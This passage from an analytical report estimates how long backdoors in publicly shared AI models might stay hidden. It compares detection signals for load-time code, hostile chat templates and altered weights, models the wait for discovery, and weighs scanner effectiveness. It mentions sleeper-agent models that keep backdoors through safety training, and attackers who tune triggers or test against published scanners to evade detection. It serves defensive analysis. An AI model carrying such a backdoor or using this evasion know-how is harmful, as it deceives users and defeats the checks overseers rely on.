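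Nobody has made a comparable measurement for backdoors in weights, and without one, a scanner's alarms are hard to interpret. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag about nine of the ten backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones. Investigators would have to check roughly 115 alarms for each real backdoor they found, and the dwell time would include the wait for that investigation.

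### Which signals carry over to a model

Whether the detection channels from the software cases work for a model depends on which part of it the attacker changed.

| Channel | Code that runs when the model loads | Hostile chat template | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use and latency | Yes, if the payload works hard | Very little | No, if the size and format are unchanged |
| Network traffic | Yes | Only if a user or agent follows the instruction | Only through an agent's actions |
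| Checksums | Only for a file replaced after publication | Only for a file replaced after publication | Only for a file replaced after publication |
| Warnings and crashes | Yes, if the code has mistakes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Account alerts | If the attacker stole an account | If the attacker stole an account | If the attacker stole an account |
| Automated scanning | Good for known malware, weaker for new code | Good if the original template is available | Works for some backdoors in laboratory tests |
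| Behaviour seen by users | Rarely | When the trigger appears, or always if there is none | When the trigger appears, or always if there is none |

Code hidden in a model file leaves the same evidence as any other malware, such as the processor use of the miner in the fake Qwen2 models.

A hostile template leaves one small trace that altered weights don't. If a trigger makes the template insert a 40-token instruction, the model receives 40 more tokens than the user's message and the normal template account for. Many programs report how many tokens they process, so an operator could compare that count with the expected one. A hostile template without a trigger would add the same number of tokens to every conversation, and the operator might come to regard the higher count as normal.

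Altering a model's weights adds no computation per token, but a backdoor can still change running time indirectly, for instance by making answers longer. This is a weak clue because answers vary in length anyway.

A model connected to tools gives investigators more to look at. The model only produces text, such as a command to download a file, and a separate program carries it out. That program can record every command and refuse connections to addresses not on an approved list. A backdoor that makes an agent send data to an unfamiliar server would then leave a log entry or a refused connection, much like the traffic the Justice Department noticed. But this evidence appears only after the backdoor is triggered, and investigators could overlook it among the ordinary traffic of an agent that installs packages and visits websites all day.

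Of the signals that reveal software compromises, account alerts change least when the target is a model. If an attacker stole a well-known developer's password and replaced a model, the login from a new device would look the same as in a software attack. But in the Hugging Face cases of 2026, the attackers opened their own accounts, so there was no stolen login to detect.

Checksums and signatures have the same weakness for models as for software. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of an npm package, all with valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how someone built a package. Mascellino (2026) describes another case from the following month in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. A signed record of how a developer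 trained a model could likewise confirm that the weights came from the developer's systems, but not that those systems were free of attackers at the time.

### Why a model cannot simply be rebuilt

In several software attacks, the published artifact differed from its source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats such a mismatch as a warning sign, with LiteLLM as its example. Rebuilding xz from its public repository would have exposed the same kind of mismatch.

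The equivalent for a model would be to retrain it, which outsiders can rarely do. Developers of large models often don't publish their training data, and training can cost more than an examiner could pay. Even with the data and the money, retraining would probably produce different weights.

Rounding is one reason. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits:

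- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000. Adding 4 again gives 1,004, which also rounds to 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but training spreads an enormous number of additions over many processors, which may not finish in the same order each time. A tiny difference in one step changes the starting point of the next. Two training runs can therefore produce different weights and checksums even if nobody tampered with either, so a mismatch would not show tampering.

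A fine-tuned model, which someone has made by training an existing model further, can at least be compared with its base. An examiner subtracts one set of weights from the other:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base).

If the developer claims to have changed only a few layers, changes in other layers contradict the claim. The examiner can also give the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts and look for differences on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning. For example, there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning a model on recipes would make it write less secure code.

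Comparing two versions of a program is easier than comparing two versions of a model because a programmer can read each added line and work out what it does. Honest fine-tuning may change millions of weights, so subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows where the changes are but not what they are for. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, since both models would contain it.

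### A simple estimate of the wait

If the weights give no other sign, discovery depends on somebody noticing bad behaviour. Three numbers give a rough idea of how long that takes:

- *N* is the number of times people use the model each day.
- *p* is the probability that a single use activates the payload.
- *q* is the probability that someone recognises an activation as suspicious and reports it.

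On average the payload activates *Np* times a day, which leads to *Npq* reports a day. If activations are independent and the three numbers stay constant, the mean wait for the first report is

1/(*Npq*) days.

The table uses *N* = 1,000,000 and *q* = 0.001, meaning that people report one activation in a thousand. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real backdoor.

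| Chance that a use activates the payload (*p*) | Activations a day | Reports a day | Mean wait for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 days |

A million days is more than 2,700 years, so people would stop using the model long before anyone reported it. Actual waits would vary widely around these means. With a mean of 10 days, there is a 37% chance that nobody reports anything in the first 10 days and a 5% chance that nobody does in the first 30.

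The average number of activations before the first report is 1/*q*, or 1,000, in every row. A rarer trigger lengthens the wait but doesn't increase that average, so dwell time is a poor measure of harm. A backdoor that lasts for years may have acted only a few times, although an attacker who reserves it for valuable targets could do a lot of damage each time.

The value of *q* depends on what the payload does. When Grok brought up South African politics in answers about baseball, many people noticed something was wrong. A security flaw in a few lines of generated code looks like an ordinary mistake, so *q* might be one in a million. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the mean wait would then be 10,000 days instead of 10.

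The event-stream case gives a rough check on these magnitudes. According to Ohm and colleagues, event-stream averaged about 1.5 million downloads a week, so there were about 5 million in the 24 days before Seric's bug report. If each download counts as one use, *p* × *q* was about one in 5 million. A model with a million uses a day and the same combined probability would get its first report after about five days. This is a single observation, and automated systems made many of the downloads with nobody watching. The event-stream warning also appeared without any secret trigger, so a backdoor with one would probably go unreported for longer.

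The formula gives the mean wait for the first report, which may not reveal the cause. If only a fraction *r* of reports lead to the cause, the mean wait to identify it becomes 1/(*Npqr*). If one report in ten does, the 10 days in the table become 100. Three organisations investigated SUNBURST's effects before FireEye identified it, and Anthropic received complaints for weeks before it understood the faults in Claude.

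An attacker may also activate the backdoor personally instead of waiting for a user to type the trigger. The number of users then hardly affects how long the backdoor stays hidden. If the attacker uses it ten times a year and each use has a 1% chance of exposing it, exposure takes ten years on average.

### Adding a scanner

A scanner can find a backdoor that nobody has activated. Suppose someone scans every public model once every 30 days with a tool that finds half of all backdoors. If each scan were an independent attempt, the chance of missing a backdoor ten times in a row would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and almost no backdoor would go undetected for a year.

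But repeated scans with the same tool are not independent. A tool that applies the same tests to the same file gives the same result, so a backdoor that escapes the first scan also escapes the tenth. If the tool can recognise 50% of backdoors, the other half are still there after ten scans.

A repeated scan can find something new if the tool has improved, if the tool makes some choices at random, or if the file has changed. On 23 November, a tool that read only chat templates would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's first model, although the file already contained the hidden program. After Mir2k replaced the template on 26 November, the same tool could have flagged the model. Scanners can also become less effective over time, and *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* examines this decline in npm tools based on machine learning.

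Using a different scanner helps more if it can catch backdoors the first one misses. Two independent scanners that each miss half of all backdoors would together miss a quarter. If both look for the same features, they may still miss half. The antivirus and pickle scanners missed Mir2k's files, but Düzgün's comparison of lengths caught them.

Scanning and reports can be combined in one estimate. Take the trigger that appears once in a million uses, with a mean wait of 1,000 days for a report. Now add a monthly scan that finds 88% of backdoors, the rate at which Microsoft's scanner found fixed-response backdoors in its tests. These are found after 15 days on average. The other 12% have to wait for a report. The overall average is about

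0.88 × 15 + 0.12 × 1,000 ≈ 133 days,

although half of the backdoors are found within about 17 days. The malicious packages studied by Ohm and colleagues had a similar pattern, with an average far above the median, probably because they too were a mixture of easy and difficult cases. The 88% is optimistic for real attacks, since an attacker can test a backdoor against a published scanner before releasing it.

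### Plausible ranges for a compromised model

These ranges are judgements based on the cases and estimates above. They assume a public model and run from release to identification.

| Kind of compromise | Plausible dwell time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when the model loads | One day to two months | The payload acts on most machines, and security companies examine popular uploads |
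| Hostile chat template or other instructions | A few days to six months | Someone scans templates across the whole site every few months |
| Altered weights that affect ordinary answers | A few hours to one month | Many people use the model, and the operator investigates complaints |
| Altered weights with a hidden trigger | Several months to the whole time the model is in use | Ordinary users rarely enter the trigger, and nobody routinely scans weights |

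**Code that runs on loading.** The lower figure comes from ARTEX, whose malicious models lasted less than a day, and the upper one is close to the 67-day median for malicious packages. The time could be much shorter for a popular model, since outsiders found the LiteLLM and axios compromises within about an hour, and AI assistants now let more people analyse suspicious code. It could also be longer, because 41% of the packages in the 2020 study checked for some condition before acting, and people elsewhere would see no sign of a payload that runs only on one company's servers. An obscure model could go undetected for years, as function-flag did.

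**Hostile instructions.** Düzgün found the malicious templates within six days, and the scan turned up nothing older. But one person's scan doesn't guarantee another, and if someone scanned a site every six months, a malicious template would stay up for three months on average. Hugging Face could shorten this to minutes by comparing each new template with the original developer's. Malicious templates would last longer on sites that nobody scans and in models whose original developer never published a template. Attackers might also write instructions that look like the harmless ones in legitimate templates.

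For altered weights that affect ordinary answers, the range comes from Grok and Claude, where accidental or unauthorised changes lasted between a few hours and 34 days. Those companies could fix the problem themselves as soon as they understood it. But volunteers who share a model on Hugging Face usually have no team to read complaints, and users may decide the model is bad and delete it.

The time needed to discover a hidden trigger is the hardest to estimate because no real example is publicly known. Discovery could take only weeks if the trigger is a broad topic, since such triggers tend to respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. It could also take only weeks if a site adopts a scanner like Microsoft's and the backdoor is of a kind the scanner recognises. If the attacker replaces a model that somebody already monitors, the monitoring could reveal a change within hours, but it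 would not show that the change was malicious.

The case for a longer figure is stronger at present. The attacker can make the trigger as rare as necessary, no known side effect exposes it, and most people who download a model never test its weights. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase therefore seems more likely to last over a year than under one. The practical limit is when people stop using the model, but even then the backdoor could survive in fine-tuned copies. Developers often build new models by fine-tuning old ones, and Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through ordinary safety training.
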